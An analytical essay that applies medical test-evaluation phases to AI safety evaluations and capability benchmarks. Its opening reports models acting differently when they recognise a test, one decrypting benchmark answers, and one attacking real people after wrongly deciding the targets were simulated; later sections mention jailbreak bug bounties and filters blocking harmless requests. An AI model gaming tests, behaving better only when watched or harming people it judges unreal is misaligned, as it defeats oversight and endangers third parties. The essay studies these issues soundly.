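A model's awareness that it is being tested can shift results in either direction. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of the test and less when researchers added it. Awareness can also raise a capability score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes runs in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers. A model may also behave worse if it thinks nothing is real. During an AISI hacking evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were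 simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model suspects a simulation.

### Finding out whether recognition changes behaviour

The simplest experiment gives a model the same task with and without a sentence saying that the task is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports this experiment on a task that tempts models to cheat. A line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice spent a few days on the work and used one task, chosen because it seemed likely to show a difference,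 so the size of the drop may not be the same on other tasks.

A negative result is harder to interpret. If a model already suspects a test in 96% of cases, one more hint can hardly raise that rate, and the model's behaviour may stay the same for that reason alone. The hint may also work as an instruction. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the evaluation's purpose improved its performance if the purpose was correct and lowered it if the purpose was wrong. The effect depended on what the model took the evaluators to want.

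Evaluators therefore need to reduce suspicion as well as add to it. They can suppress the internal activity that accompanies suspicion, as in the experiments Hobbhahn describes, and compare the effect with that of an equally strong but unrelated change, in case any interference makes the model behave worse. They can also make the test more like real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work as evaluations or real use. It classified as evaluations at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional evaluations, 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Its reasoning mentioned an alignment evaluation in 26.8% of a set of tests for scheming, 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. The simulation's rates were close to those for real use, so recognition should distort its results much less than those of the other tests.

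Until someone has done such experiments on a model, a clean result from a test it recognised should be classed as indeterminate. Apollo Research treated its early results for Claude Opus 4.6 this way. According to the company report quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo found no serious misalignment in early tests but saw so much evaluation awareness that it did not think the tests could provide much evidence either way without substantial further work.

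## Phase IV: finding out whether testing leads to better outcomes

A developer can use an evaluation that has passed Phase III to identify hazardous systems with known accuracy. The evaluation reduces harm only if somebody acts on the result and the action works. In the biology evaluation, for example, a model scores above the threshold (the result), and the safety team concludes that the model could help a novice (the belief). Managers decide not to release it unchanged (the decision), and engineers add a filter for dangerous requests (the safeguard). Somebody who would have done damage with the model's help then fails to do so (the harm avoided).

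A weakness at any step limits how much harm the evaluation can prevent. Suppose it flags the system behind 80% of the incidents that would otherwise happen, the developer acts on 75% of those flags, and the safeguard then works half the time. The evaluation prevents 30% of the incidents (0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5). Perfect sensitivity would raise this to only 37.5%, whereas a perfect safeguard would raise it to 60%. Even a very accurate test for hidden goals might prevent little harm, since nobody knows how reliably retraining removes them.

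Sackett and Haynes allowed two exceptions to the need for a trial, and both have counterparts in AI. If an evaluation shows that a customer-service agent sends one customer's records to another, and engineers can block this and check that the fix works, no randomised trial is needed. A Phase III study that uses months without an incident as its reference standard also records outcomes, but the systems that passed might have done equally well if nobody had tested them.

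### What a Phase IV trial randomises

A Phase IV trial randomises which AI systems get an evaluation and compares what happens afterwards. The subjects are the systems, and everyone in the trial may be using AI. Other randomised trials that involve AI are easy to mistake for Phase IV trials. Uplift trials and similar trials of programmers' productivity, for example, randomise who gets an AI model, so they measure the model's effect on its users.

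A company with 200 products awaiting release could run a new evaluation on 100 of them, chosen at random, and show the results to the people who decide on release. It would handle the other 100 as usual, then count the incidents in both groups over the following six months. Nobody appears to have published such a trial.

Such a trial tests the evaluation together with the decisions and safeguards that follow it. According to *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate*, a medical trial of this type assigns patients to one of two pathways, each with a test and a treatment plan fixed in advance for each result. If the two groups of products have the same number of incidents, the evaluation may have been wrong, the managers may have ignored it, or the safeguards may have failed. Investigators should therefore record the evaluation's result, how the managers responded, and whether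 the safeguards worked. The people who decide whether an event counts as an incident should not know which group the product was in.

### Medical trials of BNP and other tests

The BNP blood test did reach Phase IV, though in emergency departments instead of general practice. A trial in Basel, published in 2004, assigned 452 patients with acute breathlessness to a rapid BNP test or to the usual assessment. Doctors admitted 75% of the tested patients to hospital, compared with 85% of the others. The median time to discharge was 8 days with the test and 11 days without it, and treatment cost about a quarter less with the test. Within 30 days, 10% of the tested patients and 12% of the others had died, a difference that chance could explain.

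*B-type natriuretic peptide testing, clinical outcomes, and health services use* (Schneider, Lam and colleagues, 2009) reports a larger trial, which randomised 612 severely breathless patients at two Australian hospitals and found that testing had almost no effect. The test identified heart failure well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.87, but 86% of the tested patients and 87% of the untested ones were admitted to hospital. Length of stay and emergency department treatment did not differ either.

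Schneider and colleagues point out that most of their patients needed a hospital bed anyway, so the results might not apply to milder cases. This cannot fully explain why the trials disagree, because Basel admitted nearly as large a share of its untested patients. Untested patients in Basel did stay more than twice as long as those in the Australian trial, which left more room for testing to shorten stays. Part of the disagreement may also be chance. The Australian 95% interval runs from a fall of 6.5 percentage points in admissions to a rise of 4.5, and the Basel figures give a fall of roughly 3 to 17 points. A true fall of about 5 points would fit both trials.

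A Canadian trial of a closely related blood test came out in between. Unbound Medicine's *NT-BNP reduces cost and rehospitalization rates in dyspneic patients* reports that testing lowered costs and readmission rates but did not change deaths or the length of the hospital stay. *Meta-analysis* (Lam, Cameron and colleagues, 2010) combined five trials with 2,513 patients and found that testing shortened the stay by about 1.2 days (95% interval 0.1 to 2.3). The odds ratio for death was 0.96, but its interval of 0.65 to 1.41 is compatible with either substantial benefit or substantial harm, so twelve years after the Belgian study of BNP, researchers still could not tell whether the test saved lives.

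BNP is not unusual in this respect. *Diagnostic tests often fail to lead to changes in patient outcomes* (Siontis and colleagues, 2014) collected 140 randomised trials that made 153 comparisons. Patients did significantly better in 28 of the comparisons (18%). Effects on health barely correlated with effects on further treatment (r = 0.18) or with the accuracy of the test (r = −0.24). The second correlation is weak evidence because, judging by its P value of 0.51, it probably rests on only about ten comparisons.

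Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks (2015), in *Test-treatment RCTs are sheep in wolves' clothing*, objected that accuracy is only one way in which a test can affect health. In one trial, bedside ultrasound got injured patients to surgery in an average of 57 minutes instead of 166, and the speed probably accounts for most of the benefit. They also argued that many of the trials were too small. The 49 that evaluated diagnostic tests had a median of 372 patients. A small trial can easily miss a real benefit, so the 18% doesn't mean that the other tests were useless.

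Even a very large trial can miss a real benefit if it measures the wrong outcome. *How to create PICO questions about diagnostic tests* (Luijendijk, 2021) uses the Swedish Two-County trial of breast cancer screening as an example. Mammography had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 96%. Over ten years, breast cancer killed 0.2% of women with screening and 0.3% without, but 9.4% of women in both groups died from any cause. Luijendijk concludes that screening did not reduce women's risk of dying, which is somewhat firmer than the data support. Detecting a fall from 9.4% to 9.3% in all deaths would take about 1.3 million women in each group, and the trial had 133,000 altogether. A trial of an AI evaluation should likewise count all failures and keep a separate count of the incidents that the evaluation could prevent.

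### Decisions that AI evaluations have prompted

AI evaluations have changed decisions, which many tests do not. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to selected organisations for defensive security work, under the name Project Glasswing. The company's reason was that the model was good enough at security research that the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

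Techzine reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within a month, but repairs came much more slowly. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counts 1,596 vulnerabilities disclosed to the software's maintainers by early June, of which 97 (6%) had been fixed. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) finds the low number of patches strange and criticises Anthropic for not releasing the details. He also disputes that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. If he is right, the first link in the chain is undermined as well.

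The figure is low partly because Anthropic follows the industry's convention of waiting 90 days before publishing a flaw, and in early June only two months had passed since the project began. But even a patch prevents harm only if users install it before an attacker exploits the flaw. The restriction was also meant to keep the model away from attackers. The outcome there is the number of attacks prevented, and with only one model and one decision, there is no comparison case from which to estimate it.

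The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 show the first four links more clearly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that models of this class beat specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The company cites such abilities as a reason it no longer trusted its earlier filters, which blocked only a narrow set of questions about bioweapons. When it launched Fable 5 in June, it passed most biology and chemistry requests and many about hacking to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

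Anthropic also had outsiders attack the safeguards through a bug bounty. In more than 1,000 hours, they found no universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that lets a user work with a model as if it had no safeguards. This is evidence that the safeguards work, but it doesn't show how many attackers would have used Fable 5 for biology, whether they would have succeeded, or whether they turned to another model instead.

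### Why a changed decision is not yet a better outcome

Changed decisions are visible within days, so evaluators may want to count them instead of outcomes. *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* sets out when a changed treatment can stand in for better health. If a new test is supposed to find more cases, it must be more sensitive, and treatment must do the additional patients more good than harm. Similarly, Fable 5's stricter filters must stop more dangerous requests, and the benefit of stopping them must outweigh the help that legitimate users lose.

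Counting every added safeguard as a success would include some that don't last. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had secretly limited the model's usefulness for AI research and dropped the policy the day after the launch, following accusations of sabotage from researchers and developers.

It can also be hard to tell whether a result changed the decision, because that requires knowing what people would have done without the result. Lijmer and colleagues report that in the early 1970s, researchers at the University of Michigan wanted to measure how an X-ray of the urinary tract affected treatment, but doctors refused to write a treatment plan for a patient who had not yet had the X-ray. An AI developer could record its release plan, including the safeguards it intends to use, before it sees the evaluation results. Outsiders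 could then see whether the plan changed.

Lijmer and colleagues doubt that studying changes in decisions can ever substitute for measuring outcomes, since doctors may change their plans wrongly or fail to change them when they should. They still see a use for studying decisions. If a trial finds no benefit, such a study can show whether people ignored the results, which is a problem an organisation can fix.

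### Designs for a trial of an evaluation

Randomly denying a potentially dangerous model any safety testing would be indefensible. But most AI products don't pose that kind of danger, and evaluators rarely have time to test all of them thoroughly. Evaluators can therefore choose at random which of these products to test thoroughly.

Medical researchers use several designs for such situations. *Evaluating the impact of malaria rapid diagnostic tests on patient-important outcomes* covers 24 studies. Ten of them randomised whole groups, such as clinics, four randomised individual patients, and four compared results before and after the test was introduced. Twenty-one measured effects on treatment, but only 13 measured effects on health. The table adapts designs like these to AI evaluations.

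| Design | How it works | What can distort the result |
|---|---|---|
| Random order of testing | All products will get the evaluation, but a lottery decides which go first. Investigators compare early products with those still waiting | Teams may delay a release or add precautions while they wait, and the comparison ends when the last product is tested |
| Random allocation of effort | Every product gets the basic evaluation, and a random half also gets two more weeks of expert attack | Teams share lessons and filters, so products in the other half benefit too |
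| Staggered introduction | Departments or regions adopt the evaluation at different dates, in random order | Later periods have newer models and different users, so the analysis must compare departments within the same month |
| Before and after a new law | Investigators compare incident rates before and after the law requires testing or audits | Models, users and reporting rules change at the same time |

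In all four designs, products that get more testing may also get more scrutiny afterwards. Their teams know what to look for and may report incidents that would go unnoticed elsewhere, which could make the evaluation look harmful. Investigators can reduce this bias by searching for incidents in the same way in every group, for example by having reviewers read equal-sized random samples of logs.

Random allocation of testing effort is probably the best place to start, because every product still gets tested and evaluators already need to know whether the extra two weeks are worthwhile. Its main weakness is that products often share an underlying model. If testers find a flaw in one product and engineers correct the model, every product built on it improves, and the two groups look alike even though the testing worked. Randomising whole families of products would prevent much of this, but it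 leaves fewer independent subjects.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027, which gives investigators a chance to compare outcomes before and after. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the New York law will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Reported incidents may therefore rise in 2027 simply because companies have to report them. California's similar law has been in force since January 2026, so the period before 2027 is already partly regulated. Investigators also can't use other states for comparison, since the same companies sell the same models everywhere.

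A later comparison would better isolate the effect of audits. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that the annual independent audits required by the Illinois law begin only in 2028. Reports from 2027 could therefore serve as a baseline, since much the same reporting rules would apply in both years. Newer models would still make it hard to tell which changes came from the audits. Smaller developers not covered by the laws could show part of the change due to newer models, although they differ from large developers in many ways besides audits.

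### How many deployments a trial needs

Suppose 2% of deployments have a serious incident without the evaluation and 1% have one with it. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each group needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times (0.0196+0.0099)}{0.01^2} \approx 2{,}300$$

deployments, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two incident rates. Investigators would expect about 46 incidents in one group and 23 in the other.

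This is optimistic, because the evaluation would have to prevent half of all incidents. The chain at the start of this section prevents 30%, so the rate would fall only to 1.4%, and each group would need about 7,300 deployments. Rarer incidents require even larger groups, with about 23,500 deployments in each to detect a fall from 0.2% to 0.1%. Catastrophes are rarer still, so no trial of realistic size could measure an effect on them.

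The formula also treats deployments as independent. If a trial randomises products with 50 deployments each, and incidents within a product have a correlation of 0.05, the number of deployments needed in the original example grows by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45. Each group then needs about 8,000 deployments, spread over 160 products.

Comparing a new evaluation with an existing one is harder still, because the two will agree about most systems. Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks give a medical example in which 20% of patients have the disease and the better test detects 20 percentage points more of them, so only 4% of all patients get different treatment. They calculate that the trial must therefore be 25 times as large. That holds if the outcome can occur only in that 4%. If it occurs about as often in the other patients, the difference shrinks to a twenty-fifth while the random variation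 stays the same, so the trial must be 625 times as large.

One remedy is to give every subject both tests and randomise only those whose results differ. *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate* studies this design. A company could run both evaluations on all its products and, when the results conflict, randomly choose which one to act on. Products with matching results would be treated the same way in either group, so leaving them out loses no information about which evaluation leads to better outcomes. The company would sometimes have to release a product that one evaluation had flagged, which is acceptable for a clumsy shopping assistant but not for a model suspected of helping with bioweapons.

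When no trial is feasible, researchers can estimate each link separately and multiply the estimates, as in the 30% example. Medical assessors call this a linked evidence approach. *Evidence synthesis to inform model-based cost-effectiveness evaluations of diagnostic tests* mentions it as an alternative to slow trials, which often end after the technology has changed. This problem is worse for AI because developers replace models within months. But multiplying assumes that the links are unrelated. If the hazards that an evaluation detects are also the easiest to guard against, a safeguard's average success rate will understate how well it works on flagged systems. Estimates for different links may also come from different kinds of systems.

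### Delay, false alarms and false reassurance

Testing can lead to worse outcomes, and an accuracy study will not show this. *Too much versus too little* (2024) lists harms from overusing medical tests, including false positives, direct injury, and unnecessary diagnoses that lead to further tests and treatment.

Delay is the simplest harm that AI evaluation can cause. Holding back a model that finds software flaws protects people from attackers, but it also keeps the model from defenders outside the group chosen to have access. A fair comparison has to count outcomes from when a product is ready for testing, not from its release. Otherwise, a product that the evaluation delays for six months will seem to have had six months without incidents and without any harm from the delay.

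False alarms affected ordinary users of Fable 5. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" was answered by the weaker model. Anthropic had said at launch that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85%. If the new filters stop dangerous requests as well as the old ones did, most of the earlier interventions on biology requests were unnecessary.

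A single alarming result can also set off a series of disruptive reactions. In June, Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government responded with the export order that cut off access to the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the one demonstration attack. If so, the result was not evidence of any special danger, but this account comes from the company that the order hurt. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

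The harm from false reassurance is harder to notice because it comes from precautions that nobody took. Suppose 20 models have a hidden goal, and close monitoring after release would catch 15 of them before they did damage, leaving 5. A developer introduces an audit that catches 18 of the 20, retrains those 18, and stops the monitoring because it trusts the audit. If retraining removes the goal from only 9 of them, the other 9 are released without monitoring, along with the 2 that the audit missed. The number of harmful models has risen from 5 to 11, even though the audit has a sensitivity of 90%.

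## Which phase capability benchmarks have reached

The phase of a benchmark depends on the studies that compare its scores with something else. Five questions about such a study show where it belongs:

1. Did the investigators establish the target condition without using the score? If not, the study does not bring the benchmark into Phase I.
2. Did they know each subject's condition before the test? If so, go to question 3. If not, go to question 4.
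3. Did they start from the score and work out how likely the condition was? If so, it is a Phase II study. If they only compared the scores of the two groups, it is Phase I.
4. Would somebody who uses the test really be in doubt about subjects like these? If so, it is a Phase III study. If not, it counts as Phase II at most.
5. Did they compare what happened with testing and without it? Only such a study is Phase IV.

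The answers apply to one use of a benchmark, so the same benchmark can be in different phases for different decisions. Reaching a phase means only that somebody has studied that phase's question, not that the test did well. For example, BNP reached Phase III among referred patients and did badly.

A more precise score does not help answer the first question. A model that answers 9,000 of 10,000 questions correctly scores 90%, with a 95% interval of about 89.4% to 90.6%. This narrow interval describes only how well the model answers questions of this kind, unless someone has found out by other means what models with such a score can do.

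### Knowledge tests compared with other tests

Multiple-choice knowledge tests usually fail at Phase I. Their makers intend them to measure knowledge or reasoning, but nobody has an independent way to find out how much a model knows. Some tests come with scores from experts and novices, which are Phase I evidence about people. For models, researchers mostly compare one test with another.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They labelled each benchmark with its intended concept, such as knowledge, reasoning or bias, and ranked the models on each one. If the labels are right, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models in much the same order, which social scientists call convergent validity. A reasoning benchmark should agree less with a knowledge benchmark,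 which they call discriminant validity. Desai and colleagues dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose rankings depended on how the models formatted their answers, leaving 48.

The capability benchmarks agreed with one another, but reasoning benchmarks agreed about as well with knowledge benchmarks as with each other. Only summarisation was distinct from the other capabilities. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed weakly or not at all. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

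At least one benchmark, BBQ, may be mislabeled as a test of social bias. In one of its questions, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model has to answer which of them is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't contain enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with their rankings on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues add that developers often report no other bias benchmark when they release a model.

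Agreement between two tests doesn't show that either is right. Two blood tests whose results both rise with age would agree in a group of mixed ages even if neither could detect a weak heart. General ability may have a similar effect here, since more capable models do better at almost everything, and Desai and colleagues did not adjust for it. Weak agreement is also ambiguous, because "bias" may cover several separate things. This kind of comparison can expose a mislabelled benchmark, but it doesn't reach Phase I because it has no target condition.

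Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, came closer to Phase II by testing whether benchmark scores predict performance on other tasks. They gave 23 open models from six families four well-known commonsense benchmarks and eight other tasks that should require common sense. The benchmark scores best predicted how well models worked out what a character wrongly believes and judged whether a sequence of physical events is plausible. The scores predicted performance on most of the other tasks poorly or only on some measures. None of the correlations was statistically significant after adjustment for model size, family and scores on three unrelated benchmarks, though a sample of 23 models is only large enough to detect a strong correlation.

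A buyer would have done badly by choosing a model from the top of these benchmarks. On average, the three best models on a benchmark and the three best on a task had about one model in common, and models moved six places between the two rankings. Improving the benchmarks didn't help. WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell who or what an ambiguous word refers to, had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the false-belief task, but a reworded version had a correlation of 0.35.

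The eight tasks are themselves short tests, one with only 31 items, so noise in the tasks could explain some of the poor predictions. The main problem also remains, because although Gevers and Daelemans reasoned from score to outcome, as in Phase II, their outcome was another test score.

### A medical exam and the people who use the model

For one knowledge test, MedQA, researchers have measured what happens when people use the model. MedQA consists of questions in the style of medical licensing exams. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios. Participants had to choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had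 listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most searched the internet or relied on what they knew.

When the models received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5%, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times theirs. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. Their users did so in less than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

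In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out details that the model needed. Even so, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, about twice as often as users included one in their final answer.

Bean and colleagues then scored each model on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. These scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the model. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while its users succeeded less than 20% of the time. The researchers also replaced the participants with simulated patients played by another AI model, but the results were only weakly related to those of real people.

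As a study of MedQA this is tiny, but it has the main features of Phase III. The target condition is that the model helps people without medical training, and the randomised trial is the reference standard. There was also real doubt about whether the models would help, since people were already asking chatbots about their health. The models mostly reached the exam's approximate pass mark of 60%. If a pass counts as a prediction that a model will help, the prediction was wrong for all three models. With three models, the 95% interval for MedQA's specificity runs from zero to 71%.

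All three models are now several generations old, and current ones may be better at getting information from users, so the percentages no longer describe what people can expect from a chatbot. But the exam still can't show whether a model would get the relevant facts from a worried user who doesn't know what matters, because its questions supply those facts.

### Code that passes and code that maintainers accept

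Coding benchmarks have better evidence, because software projects already have maintainers who decide which code to accept. METR's blinded review of AI-written changes from SWE-bench Verified gives a rough idea of how accurately the benchmark's grader judges a single change. Five models each attempted 95 problems, producing 475 changes. The grader passed 265, and maintainers reviewed all of those but only 31 of the 210 that failed.

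METR doesn't report a sensitivity or specificity, but its averages imply that the maintainers accepted about 99 of the 265 passing changes, or 37%. If the one problem in 27 where the grader had rejected valid work is typical of all 210 failed changes, about eight of them were acceptable:

| | Maintainers would accept | Maintainers would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the grader | 99 | 166 |
| Failed the grader | 8 | 202 |

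The grader's sensitivity is then about 93% and its specificity about 55%, a pattern similar to BNP's in the referral clinic. The sensitivity depends on that one problem in 27, and given the 95% interval for this share, it could be anywhere from 71% to nearly 100%. Correcting for the noise in the maintainers' decisions raises the specificity to about 63%.

A maintainer who receives an AI-written change is in doubt about it, so METR's study counts as Phase III, though its checking and blinding were incomplete. The maintainers were also judging solutions to old problems. METR notes that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, unlike most human developers, so better prompting might close much of the gap. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the accuracy could differ for current models.

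OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites growing contamination, meaning that models have seen the problems or their solutions in training. The research institute Epoch AI marks the benchmark as flawed on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, and leading models' pass rate on that benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The company withdrew the recommendation after an audit of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks and experienced engineers found 249.

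OpenAI estimates that 30% of the tasks are broken. If so, only 70% are sound, and at least 10 percentage points of the 80% score must come from broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that incomplete work passes. Others require details missing from the instructions, and a model that gets those details right may have seen the original solution.

### Whether programmers get more done

A company buying a coding tool cares less about single changes than about how much its programmers get done. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to save 24% of their time and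 afterwards believed it had saved 20%. Hardly anyone would have predicted a slowdown from SWE-bench Verified, where the best models of the time could solve between 40% and 52% of the problems unaided.

That result is now out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

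METR believes the real saving is larger, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that benefit most from AI. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. Experienced developers therefore probably work faster with AI now, but it is hard to tell from the trial how much faster.

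Surveys are easier to run than trials, but self-reports are a poor reference standard. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and their median estimates put the value of their work with AI at 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without it. METR's own staff, who know how badly the developers in the first trial misjudged their speed, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may also be overrepresented.

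None of these studies shows whether a higher benchmark score means a more useful tool. Each trial measured the overall effect of the tools developers were using at the time, whereas an accuracy study would need a benchmark score and a productivity figure for each of several tools. Hua's study of programmers who lost access to Claude Fable 5 compared two models, but its standard was too lenient to distinguish between them.

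### Benchmarks of paid office work

GDPval tests models on samples of paid professional work. The tasks look much more like a job than exam questions do, but the grading of the finished work is part of the test. For an employer, the target condition would be that staff who use the model produce acceptable work in less time, including time spent checking it. Nobody appears to have measured this for a range of models and compared the results with their GDPval scores. METR suspects that GDPval-AA, a version of the benchmark, overstates usefulness in the same way as SWE-bench Verified, but hasn't tested this.

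Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, investigated whether economic benchmarks measure anything that other benchmarks miss. The data came from a 6 July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard with twelve benchmarks, four of them economic. The snapshot covered 421 model configurations, counting the same model at different effort settings separately, but only 96 had a score on every benchmark. Zhu fixed the hypotheses in advance and ran two tests, which gave conflicting results.

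The structural test used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities, called factors, that could account for the pattern of scores. One factor was enough, and the economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor even after Zhu removed the trend by release date.

In the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The reduction in squared error was small but statistically clear (0.037, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055), so the benchmarks contain some information that a single overall score doesn't capture. But the advantage disappeared with tree-based prediction methods, which fitted the data less well. The three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, so the extra information isn't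 specifically about economic work.

The two tests can disagree because factor analysis of 96 configurations detects a second factor only if it is fairly large, whereas the predictive test can detect a small improvement. Zhu recommends reporting both. However, they use only leaderboard scores, so a benchmark could pass both tests and still fail the first question of the placing procedure.

### A collection of failures

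Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, examine 28 deployment cases in education, healthcare, software and law, and conclude that the gap between scores and usefulness is systematic. The cases can't support this conclusion, because they don't say how they found them, and their table lists only systems that looked good on some measure and fell short on another. Such cases can show something about how scores and usefulness diverge, but not how often, just as a doctor couldn't estimate BNP's error rate from 28 patients it had misclassified.

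The paper also gives different totals for the cases in its collection, with 24, 25 and 28 appearing in different places. Several of the systems, including a hospital's sepsis alarm and a score for predicting reoffending, are not generative AI. One case, about AI-written study notes, relies on general research into memory and doesn't involve a deployed system.

Some of the cases still illustrate the risk of choosing the wrong target condition. One algorithm selected patients for extra care by predicting their costs, on the assumption that the sickest patients cost the most. At the same risk score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed this disparity.

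### Ranking models and tracking progress

Benchmark makers can reply that they only want to rank models and track progress, which, as with the thermometer, requires no cut-off and so no Phase III study. METR says its findings are no reason to stop comparing models by benchmark. Even Mondal and Bhardwaj find benchmarks very valuable for low-stakes tracking and rapid development. Zhu's results also support the reply, since a plain average captured most of the differences between models.

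Tracking progress still requires sound tasks that models have not seen in training. OpenAI says that SWE-bench Verified gave a strong signal of progress early on, before contamination made it unreliable. The direction of progress is easier to establish than its speed. In METR's study, the share of changes that maintainers would accept rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automated score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only models that were the best of their time, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference.

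Rankings are most reliable when the models differ widely, but buyers usually choose between models that are close together. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor, so a ranking of models released many months apart largely shows which ones are newer. Let *r* be the correlation between benchmark score and usefulness across all models, and let the scores on a company's shortlist be spread *u* times as widely as the scores of all models. If the relationship is linear and equally noisy throughout, the correlation within the shortlist is

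$$r_{\text{shortlist}} = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}.$$

If *r* is 0.9 and the spread is one quarter as wide, the correlation falls to 0.46. A benchmark that ranks models very well in general would then be only a weak guide to the few the company is considering. METR's review shows how close scores can mislead. GPT-5 passed the grader on 61 of the 95 problems and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality.

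The defence fails when somebody uses a score to decide whether a model is good enough, because a ranking only compares models with each other. The best of five coding tools may still slow programmers down, and the best medical chatbot may leave patients no better off than a web search would.

### The verdict for each kind

No capability benchmark appears to have reached Phase IV. The trials by Becker, Bean and their colleagues randomised access to AI models, not the use of benchmark results. A lower placing in the table means that evidence is missing, so GDPval could still prove to be an excellent guide to office work when it is tested.

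| Benchmark and use | Phase reached | Main limit of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test, to judge what a model knows or how well it reasons | Not yet in Phase I | Researchers have compared it only with other tests |
| Medical exam questions, to judge whether a chatbot helps the public | Phase III, with a poor result | Only three models, all of them old |
| Coding benchmark, to judge whether a single change is acceptable | Phase III, incomplete, with good sensitivity and modest specificity | Maintainers checked few of the changes that failed, and the models date from 2024 and 2025 |
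| Coding benchmark, to choose the tool that helps programmers most | Not yet in Phase I | No study has a sound measure of productivity for several tools with different scores |
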